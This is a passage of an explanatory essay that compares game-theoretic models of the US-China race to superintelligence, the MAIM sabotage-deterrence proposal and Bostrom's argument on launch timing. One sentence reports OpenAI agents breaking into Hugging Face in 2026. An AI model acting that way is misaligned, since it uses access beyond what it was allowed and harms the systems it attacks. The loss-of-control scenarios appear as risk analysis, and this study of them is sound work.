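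The example leaves out war and tyranny at home. Suppose that going ahead also carries a 6% chance of a catastrophic war and a 5% chance of ending American democracy, and that these count as equally bad and cannot happen together. The total is then 21%, and holding back is slightly better. The example also treats China's 20% as fixed. If an agreement with inspections cut it to 8%, holding back would be better even without the extra dangers. A defender of racing could instead assume that China had a 60% chance of building superintelligence whatever the United States did. Going ahead would then be far better, even with the extra dangers, as long as it stopped China. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much American conduct affects Chinese conduct, which is why Katzke and Futerman think each country would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

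### How a defender of racing could reply

A defender could object that Katzke and Futerman treat belief as all or nothing. A government that sees a one-in-five chance that superintelligence will be decisive has good reason to fund laboratories but little reason to bomb a nuclear power's data centres. China could therefore compete hard without coming close to a preventive war. This reply greatly weakens the claim that a rival must be either ignorant or ready to attack. But the same doubt also weakens the case for an American race. If winning has only a one-in-five chance of being decisive, the United States should accept correspondingly less danger to win.

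Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that China would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not be enough, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a visible intelligence explosion might frighten a rival into doing the same. Fighting might also start over Taiwan rather than with an attack on a data centre. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and an AI race would make a crisis there more dangerous.

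A defender can say that American restraint does not protect Americans from a loss of control if China builds the same system. A defender can also say that courts, elections and a free press give the United States some chance of keeping its leaders in check, while a Chinese victory would offer no such chance. This argument about tyranny is strong for someone confident that those institutions would survive a secret crash programme. It would be stronger if the government set the rules for who may command the system before building it, though people in a race rarely stop to do that.

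The most promising reply is that a country could stay close to its rival, with defences good enough that nobody can dominate it, without trying to dominate anyone itself. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a race for superintelligence from the more common American goal of a general technological advantage over China, and Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. If a decisive strategic advantage requires a large lead, staying close would prevent the catastrophe that the race is supposed to prevent, and it would frighten China less. But this policy calls for matching a rival, so a country can slow down whenever the rival does, and many people who talk about winning the race want much more than to keep pace.

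The argument also leaves plenty of room for safety work. Astral Codex Ten argues that safety measures would affect the race with China so little that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt the American position. This reasoning applies to measures such as testing and would not cover a long pause, but it answers people who cite China as a reason to reject even modest rules.

### Threatening to sabotage each other's projects

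In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to stop a rival. A congressional commission had recently recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. The three objected that such a project "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide", as quoted in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. They expected China to retaliate, perhaps with a cyberattack.

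*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes instead that states use the threat of retaliation as a deterrent, an arrangement it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each power warns the others that it will disable any project that looks likely to produce superintelligence. The power would start with covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every power expects this, none gains by starting such a project, so none does. A country could then avoid domination without building superintelligence first.

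The name copies mutual assured destruction, the Cold War arrangement in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. MAIM has the advantage that carrying out the threat might destroy a data centre rather than a civilisation. States may also act in much the same way without any doctrine. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thinks that a country facing a rival's imminent superintelligence might well consider preventive action, including war, since it might not get another chance.

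Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but find several weaknesses in it. One is that it could only delay superintelligence, because algorithms and chips would keep improving while the large projects were halted. Eventually a developer would no longer need a giant data centre, so there would be no obvious target to attack.

Sabotage might also stop working. Governments at war have carried out surprisingly few cyberattacks that severely damaged the intended target, and a frontier project could use its own AI to find and repair weaknesses. The United States wants to protect its laboratories from Chinese thieves, but a laboratory that can keep out thieves can probably keep out saboteurs too, so better security could weaken deterrence. If sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only credible threat, and a state that wrongly suspected a rival of training a forbidden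 system might fire at a data centre in a nuclear power's territory.

It is also hard to say where the limit would lie. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but a training run looks much the same from outside whether it will produce a better chatbot or something that can design weapons. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count planes or missiles. If the limit is too low, states will attack ordinary commercial projects, and if it is too high, they may act too late.

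Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider the worry that states would train AI to outwit and police their rivals, and so teach it to seek power over people. They are unsure how much this would add to the risk, since states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway. They are also unsure whether deterrence would carry a higher risk of nuclear war than a race would. The delay could be valuable because researchers and governments could use it to work on alignment and verifiable agreements.

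The threat would deter Chinese leaders only if they believed that superintelligence was possible and that the United States feared it enough to attack a nuclear power over it. If jacquesthibs is right that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, some of the people building China's most advanced AI might not realise that the threat applied to them.

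## What happens when every competitor reasons the same way

If one company or country finds the rival-first argument convincing, its rivals can find it convincing for the same reasons. Each then speeds up because it expects the others to, and all of them may end up in more danger than if they had held back. Modellers can work out when this happens using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They list the players and their options, and give each player a number, called a payoff, for how much it values each possible result.

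### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Supporters of racing usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent that view with the following payoffs, with Country A's first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
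| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, objected to this picture that year in a Time article, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. In an ordinary arms race, one side can at least in theory get ahead and win. With AI, the winner may be the AI, so rushing can be the losing move. She compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because someone else might, and less carefully. Grace listed what the right choice depends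 on, including how much safety a slower pace buys, how bad it is to come second, and how others respond. The payoff table above has fixed answers to all of these built in.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs in three steps. They first cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing makes loss of control and war more likely. This alone changes nobody's choice, since 1 is still better than the 0 a side gets for holding back while the other races. They then cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, because the racer may not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation and perhaps deterrence would reduce the dangers further.

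| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others will help. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, since neither country gains by changing its choice alone.

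The payoffs also determine how likely A must think it is that B will hold back before A should do the same. With these numbers, the chance must be more than one in three. Katzke and Futerman put mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a mutual race at 1 and holding back alone at 0, which lowers the threshold to one in nine. Both sets of numbers are only illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters. The last step in their argument is also the most doubtful, because cooperation brings extra benefits only if the two countries can reach an agreement and check that both are keeping it. Without that step, holding back would be only as good as racing even if A were certain that B would hold back.

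### How bad the catastrophe has to be

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple formula for the point where one game turns into the other. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. A country that builds it alone either wins or causes a catastrophe. Let *r* be the number of times worse the catastrophe is than winning is good. Building alone is then worse than mutual restraint whenever the chance of catastrophe is above

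1 ÷ (1 + *r*).

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a trust dilemma once the risk passes 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, while Altman and Hassabis have said only that it is not zero. The post concludes that, given what the companies' leaders believe, an agreement with China should be possible in principle. One reader objected that a leader who hopes superintelligence will save them from dying of old age may value winning far more than the post assumes.

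The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose to the rival, because it compares building alone with nobody building, and the rival wins in neither case. Even an extreme fear of Chinese victory therefore cannot turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise how much trust a country needs before it should hold back. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 20% and that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it sees more than a 44% chance that its rival will. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the threshold rises to 71%. People who describe how terrible defeat would be may be making an agreement harder to reach, but they have not shown that it would be unstable.

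Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result for the research organisation RAND, with a model in which nobody stops. One of two countries is certain to build AGI, and each chooses between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost *c*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates still has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

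(0.5 − *x*) × (value of finishing first − value of finishing second) > *c*,

and a trust dilemma if the cost is greater than the left-hand side. Suppose that finishing first is worth 100, finishing second is worth 20, and *x* is 30%. The left-hand side is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a cost below that figure and a cost above it.

| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 25 |
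|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| This country alone accelerates | 66 | 51 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |
| The rival alone accelerates | 34 | 19 |

Accelerating alone beats mutual restraint by 6 when the cost is 10 but is worse by 9 when the cost is 25, so at the higher cost neither country wants to accelerate first. The last two rows, however, differ by 16 in both columns. Once the rival has accelerated, this country gains 16 by following, however large the cost is, because it bears that cost either way.

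Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, so what they earn before then matters too. In the example with a cost of 10, suppose that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. Restraint is stable if the normal pace earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 6 more. Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other side ever does, which helps as long as they expect many more rounds. Both results suggest that restraint is easier to arrange early and hardest to maintain when AGI seems close. Companies have the further problem that a better model usually brings in more revenue, so their earnings before AGI tend to reward speed.

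Playing a game repeatedly does not always make rivals more cooperative. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a game that the United States and China play once. Cooperation would bring the most growth, but the two sides end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play, destabilising new weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all make the competition fiercer in Root's model. Conditions for cooperation can appear only after Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

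### More competitors, and more knowledge of them

A choice between racing and holding back leaves out intermediate levels of caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose any level of safety from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winning team's safety level is 0.7, its AI causes a disaster 30% of the time.

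Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Armstrong and colleagues use "enmity" to describe how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team cuts safety until the extra chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra danger. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when the maximum capability is 1.

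| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, everyone knows every team's capability | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity 0.5, everyone knows every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

With more teams, each has less chance of winning at a given level of safety. It therefore has less to lose by taking risks, since those risks matter only if it wins. This weakens the argument that founding one more careful laboratory makes the race safer, though it assumes that all teams are equally willing to cut corners, and a careful founder would deny being like the rest. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more to winning than risk-taking does. Adding teams can then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a larger field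 makes it less likely that a weak team wins.

When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. A leader far ahead can take full precautions, but one with a rival close behind has to cut them to stay in front. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities cannot tell whether the race is close, so they choose a moderate level of safety.

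On this account, publishing every laboratory's progress could make a close race more dangerous. But it assumes that the teams cannot make agreements. An agreement to slow down needs inspectors to confirm that everyone is keeping to it, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder. It may be best for inspectors to report whether a developer has kept its safety commitments without revealing how close it is to finishing.

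Reducing enmity lowers the risk of disaster in every version of the model, and for two teams that know nothing, halving it removes the risk. That 0% risk is a product of the model's simple assumptions. The model also leaves out teams that hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

### Why a worse catastrophe may not slow the race

In the models of restraint described so far, a sufficiently bad catastrophe gives both sides a reason to hold back together. David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches a different conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he revised in May 2026. Two players are both able to deploy AGI, and whoever does so first is the leader. The model uses five quantities:

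- *V* is the economic value of a safe AGI.
- *S* is the share of that value that goes to the follower, which is 0 if the winner takes everything.
- *I* is the cost of the investment, which only the leader pays.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe. It rises with the time spent on safety research.
- *D* is the loss that each player suffers if the AGI is not safe.

The leader receives its share of the value if the AGI is safe, suffers the loss if it isn't, and pays for the investment either way:

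leader's payoff = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*.

The follower receives the rest of the value and suffers the same loss:

follower's payoff = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

A player wants to deploy first as soon as leading is better than following. To find that point, Tan sets the two payoffs equal:

(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is on both sides and cancels. That leaves (1 − 2*S*)π*V* = *I*, so the players rush to deploy once the value of AGI reaches

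*V* = *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)π).

This preemption threshold does not contain *D*. But a player who asked only whether deployment was worthwhile would wait until the leader's payoff was above zero. That happens at the break-even threshold,

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ ((1 − *S*)π),

which does contain *D*. Suppose that the investment costs 10, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything.

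| | *D* = 100 | *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption threshold | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Break-even threshold | 37.5 | 262.5 |

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. If AGI is worth 20 and each player loses 100 in a catastrophe, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower expects to lose 20. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. If each player loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, the leader expects to lose 194 and the follower 200. Leading is still better by 6, so the larger catastrophe doesn't change what either player does and only widens the range in which they deploy against their own interests.

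The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability still has some effect. If the chance of safety fell from 80% to 40%, the preemption threshold would double to 25, because the leader would be less likely to get its prize. Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds fire can expect to avoid the war. In that standoff, only the attacker's payoff includes the loss, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

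Tan concludes that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, though no new law required it to. This is some evidence against Tan's conclusion. An accident on that scale mostly hurts the company responsible, which has to repair its systems and its reputation, so the loss does not cancel out as it would if all competitors shared it equally. Tan's result therefore applies better to extinction than to the accidents likely to come first.

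### The saviour premium

Tan then supposes that each player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Write π_self for the chance of safety that a player gives its own system and π_rival for the chance it gives the other. If the winner takes everything, leading is better than following by

π_self × *V* − *I* + *D*(π_self − π_rival).

The last term is the saviour premium, the catastrophe that a player expects to prevent by getting there first. *D* now matters again, but it pushes players to hurry. The preemption threshold becomes

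*V* = (*I* − *D*(π_self − π_rival)) ÷ π_self.

If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, and a player's own system has an 80% chance of being safe while its rival's has a 70% chance, the premium is 10. This equals the cost of the investment, so the threshold falls from 12.5 to zero, and the player would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing. With a loss of 1,000, the premium is 100, and the player would deploy a worthless AGI even if the investment cost almost ten times as much. The players who fear the largest loss therefore have the strongest reason to rush, provided they trust their own system more than their rival's.

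This is the displacement gain from the case for a careful company, with nothing subtracted for the haste it causes. It also depends entirely on what the laboratories believe. Suppose that both systems have a 70% chance of being safe, but each laboratory believes its own has an 80% chance. Both see a premium of 10 and deploy as early as they can, even though neither displaces a worse competitor.

In 2016, Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, which they called the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people can take a step alone, the most optimistic of them effectively decides for everyone. Suppose five laboratories could each deploy a dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe enough. If their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one deploys. The saviour premium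 makes this worse by giving every laboratory a moral reason to go ahead. A laboratory that is keener to deploy than equally well-informed rivals should take their reluctance as evidence that it has made a mistake.

Tan proposes two remedies. One is a private liability, which does not cancel because only the leader stands to lose it. In the example with a loss of 100, a liability of 100 raises the preemption threshold to 37.5, where the leader breaks even. A liability of 200 raises it to 62.5, where the two players together break even, since a catastrophe hurts both. Nobody could collect the money after an extinction, so the leader would have to deposit it beforehand and would forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate. But in Tan's equation the leader pays only when the AGI is unsafe, so the remedy works as calculated only if the certifiers can tell safe systems from unsafe ones.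 Tan admits that no company or state could deposit twice the loss from a global catastrophe, though a deposit of 50 would still double the threshold to 25.

The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower received 40% of it, the threshold would again be 62.5, and with an equal split neither player would have a reason to go first. AI companies could promise this through a windfall clause, a commitment to give away part of any enormous profits. Sharing would be harder to arrange between hostile states, because a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could stop sharing and nobody could make it resume.

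Monitoring would help while a rival was clearly far from finishing, since the leader could take its time. But Tan expects competitors to sprint once monitoring shows that one of them is close to finishing. Armstrong and colleagues found much the same danger in public information. Tan therefore wants countries to combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

### When a pause is in each country's interest

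Roussel and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from a game that looks much like Tan's. Two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause until they can make it safe, and the outcome depends on four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the front-runner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
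- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is measured against the value of winning safely, which counts as 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is doubt about how or whether anyone can build superintelligence. The greater it is, the less an advantage in capability helps.

A state that races moves faster but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses has no such risk. Roussel and colleagues find four kinds of outcome, which they call worlds.

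| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, because catastrophe would be so costly that racing is not worth it |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise |
| Subversion | The front-runner pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it |
| Preemption | Both race |

Their equations determine the cost at which one world replaces another. For two equally capable states, the main thresholds are as follows.

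| | A mutual pause is stable if *C* is above | Pausing is best even against a racer if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Twice the uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the states are in the Preemption world if losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in the Trust world, and above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as winning safely is good should therefore want their own country to stop even while its rival races.

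A large lead can cause the two states to choose differently. Suppose the front-runner has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and the other values are those in the first row. It should pause whatever its rival does once the cost is above about 1.4, because racing adds danger to a contest it will probably win anyway. The laggard joins the pause only above about 3.6. Between those figures, the leader pauses and its rival tries to overtake it, which is what critics of an American pause expect China to do.

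The 15% is uncertain, and the last row of the table suggests that a smaller risk makes a mutual pause harder to sustain. The assumption that a pause removes all risk is at least as important. If each state still had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe after pausing, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7. A state that pauses in this model can also still finish first, so what Roussel and colleagues call a moratorium is closer to slow, safe development than to a ban.

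They argue that the perceived harm of losing control has been rising since 2023, and cite public statements by experts, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but the model depends on what governments believe, and none of the evidence shows that any government thinks losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

### What the disagreement comes down to

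In Tan's model, a player that holds back is no safer, because its rival deploys the same system at the same moment. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, holding back makes everyone a little safer even if the rival carries on. If two equal states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one of them pauses, it still has an 18% chance of winning, and would do so safely, so the overall risk falls to about 12.3%. Because of that 2.7-point difference, the severity of a catastrophe still affects a state's choice between racing and pausing.

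Tan's own saviour calculation compares the chance of a safe outcome if a player goes first with the chance if it holds back. It can produce both results if the first chance stays at 80%, as before, and the second varies.

| Chance of a safe outcome after holding back | Preemption threshold, *D* = 100 | Preemption threshold, *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | Below 0 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 25 | 137.5 |

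The first row is the saviour's case, and the second is Tan's basic result. In the third row, restraint makes the world safer, perhaps because the rival no longer feels hurried and tests for longer. A worse potential catastrophe then gives a player a stronger reason to wait. So the dispute is a factual one about what the rival would do if a player held back.

Tan explains his difference from Abraham and colleagues in a similar way. They model countries that have yet to choose, while he models a race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given. In that case, their results agree with his, because the shared cost drops out of their calculation too.

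Tan's assumptions fit best at the very end of a race, when two laboratories have finished similar systems, neither can see what the other is doing, and each expects the other to launch within days. If one delayed its launch, the world would still get about the same system at about the same time. Competition among the leading American companies sometimes comes close to this, since they release comparable models within weeks of one another. Even then, one company's conduct can affect another's, as OpenAI's decision to follow Anthropic in inviting outside evaluators suggests.

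The models that allow restraint fit better when the end of the race is further off, when each side can observe the other, or when the follower depends on the leader. An American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers who distil or steal American models. China has no visible crash programme to build superintelligence, so relations between the two countries look more like a trust dilemma than like Tan's endgame. The large American advantage in data centres raises the possibility of the Subversion world, in which the laggard exploits the leader's restraint.

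A government might reasonably conclude that restraint is worthwhile today but would be useless in the last month before someone builds AI that can improve itself without human help. That is a reason to negotiate early and to agree in advance on what each side will do when someone is about to build it.

None of these models determines what values its parameters should have, and most leave out war and domestic tyranny, two of the three dangers that Katzke and Futerman emphasise. Most also treat a country as a single decision-maker. As Grace pointed out, most people would hardly care whether Meta beat Microsoft, but the researchers and investors who make the decisions may care a great deal. Roussel and colleagues add that a governing party facing an election may choose differently from a country planning for decades. They also stop the game when the first superintelligence appears, although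 the loser might still build another and lose control of it.

Apart from Armstrong and colleagues, the modellers mostly offer two options, fast or slow, and pacing falls between them. Roussel and colleagues suspect that continuing development with more attention to safety would be the rational choice in a narrow range of conditions, but they have not modelled it.

They also assume that both states agree about how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose instead that one government puts the cost of losing control at 5 and an equally capable rival puts it at 1. Under the first row of thresholds, the rival races even if the first government pauses, because its estimate is below 1.6. The first government then races in response, because its estimate is below 8.9. Both would have paused if the rival had shared the first government's fears and each had trusted the other. In this case, the worried government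 would do more good by persuading its rival of the danger than by pausing alone.

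## The argument that waiting costs lives and leaves other dangers in place

According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. If a superintelligence could cure ageing and disease, having one now would prevent most of those deaths. Each year of waiting also leaves humanity exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that a superintelligence might help reduce.

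This argument for speed would apply even if one careful government ran every AI laboratory in the world and had no rivals, so it cannot be rebutted by pointing to treaties and inspections. Its strength depends on how much safer a delay would make superintelligence and on whose lives are counted.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts with a far larger loss from delay than 62 million lives a year. He estimated that the galaxies nearest to ours could support at least 10²³ people, so each second of delay in settling them loses about 10¹⁴ possible lives. An impartial utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being and gives future people the same weight as present ones, would seem to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

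Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, that impartial utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed and should want faster technology mainly where it makes extinction less likely. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use them for a billion years, reaching them a year late would lose a billionth of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of 10 million years.

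He noted that the conclusion changes for someone who holds what philosophers call a person-affecting view and cares only about people who already exist. Those people gain nothing from galaxies that humanity settles after their deaths, so it matters a great deal for them whether life-extending technology arrives in time. Bostrom's 2026 paper applies this view to superintelligence.

### The best launch date for people alive now

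In reply to the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

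(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting could make the launch safer, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait. The chance of catastrophe starts at *p* and falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which the danger shrinks. The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

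(1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less. For a 20% danger that falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the bracket comes to 1.07. The best delay is then about 0.67 years, or eight months. The table gives some of his other results.

| Yearly fall in the danger | Danger now 5% | Danger now 20% | Danger now 50% | Danger now 80% |
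|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only if the danger is high and safety research reduces it at a moderate rate. If the research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

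These figures can change a lot depending on what people care about. For a 50% danger that falls by 1% a year, the best delay in the table is zero. If people discount future years at 3%, so that distant centuries count for little, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it drops back to zero. If people are also somewhat reluctant to gamble with their lifespans, the best delay is 4.4 years, and they would launch with the danger still at 48%. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers.

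Bostrom gives more weight to the case where safety research speeds up once AGI exists. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have AGI itself, he assumes, they could reduce the danger at a rate of 70% a year for three or four months and 25% a year for the following year, before progress slows. If AGI is five years away, the danger starts at 20%, and research reduces it by 5% a year until AGI arrives, the best pause is about nine months, beginning when AGI arrives. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for about 16 months, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would come four and a half years earlier, and on his assumptions its risk would be about 10.5% instead of 9.4%.

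This is an argument for racing to AGI and then stopping, and stopping is the harder step. Abraham and colleagues found that restraint is hardest to maintain when AGI seems close, which is when Bostrom wants the pause. He favors a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, but concedes that any such lead is only a few months long, so a 16-month pause would require its competitors to stop too. He adds that a pause could do harm if development moves to less careful countries, if chips and algorithms keep improving until capability jumps suddenly, or if a temporary halt becomes permanent. For these reasons, he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

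### What people alive now want

The basic model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Its 2.5% yearly risk of death gives the right average lifespan, but it would mean about 200 million deaths next year. The real figure is 62 million, about 0.75% of the world's population, because most people are young enough to have little chance of dying soon. If the danger falls by a tenth each year, waiting is worthwhile under Bostrom's formula only when the danger is above about 19%, but with the actual death rate, a short wait is worthwhile above about 6%.

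A more basic objection is that living people want more than long lives for themselves. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that many want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that love for children is a reason to wait, but love for ageing parents is a reason to hurry. He added that he sees the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated morality and does not claim it is the right one.

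Another participant reran the model and found that even a small concern for later generations lengthens the wait. If the danger starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a purely self-interested person would wait eight months and could expect 1,120 more years of life. Someone willing to give up 10% of those years for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years. That would cut the danger at launch from about 19% to about 6%, and the person could still expect more than 1,000 years of life.

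Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, thinks the person-affecting view is a terrible basis for public decisions. He argues that any earlier generation that followed it would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. Defenders of the view can cite research by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues, who found that most people do not judge extinction to be uniquely bad when asked a simple question about it. But many more people judged it uniquely bad when told to think about the long-term consequences.

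The model also includes only two outcomes, in which either everyone dies or people live very long lives. It leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence obeys a ruler who keeps everyone else in servitude, which might be worse than an ordinary death. It also assumes that everyone receives the new medicine. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours.

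Bostrom's use of an average causes another problem. In his simplest model, a plan with a 97% chance of killing everyone is exactly as good as one that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous. Bostrom answers that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that a rise does not make the risk acceptable. His answer is fair, but readers can easily miss the distinction. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as general support for acceleration. Within days, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in *Import AI 445* under the line "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

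Bostrom expects older and sicker people to prefer an earlier launch, since they have less time to wait. Their preference also depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and in *full speed ahead* he calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Barnett's case for acceleration

Bostrom does not commit to the person-affecting view, but Matthew Barnett argues for acceleration mainly on behalf of people alive today. He expects AI to bring them faster medical progress and much greater prosperity. Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate human work. He also thinks nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, since economists disagree even about what a housing rule will do in 20 years. He adds that no one would accept a terrible war for its supposed benefits in the distant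 future.

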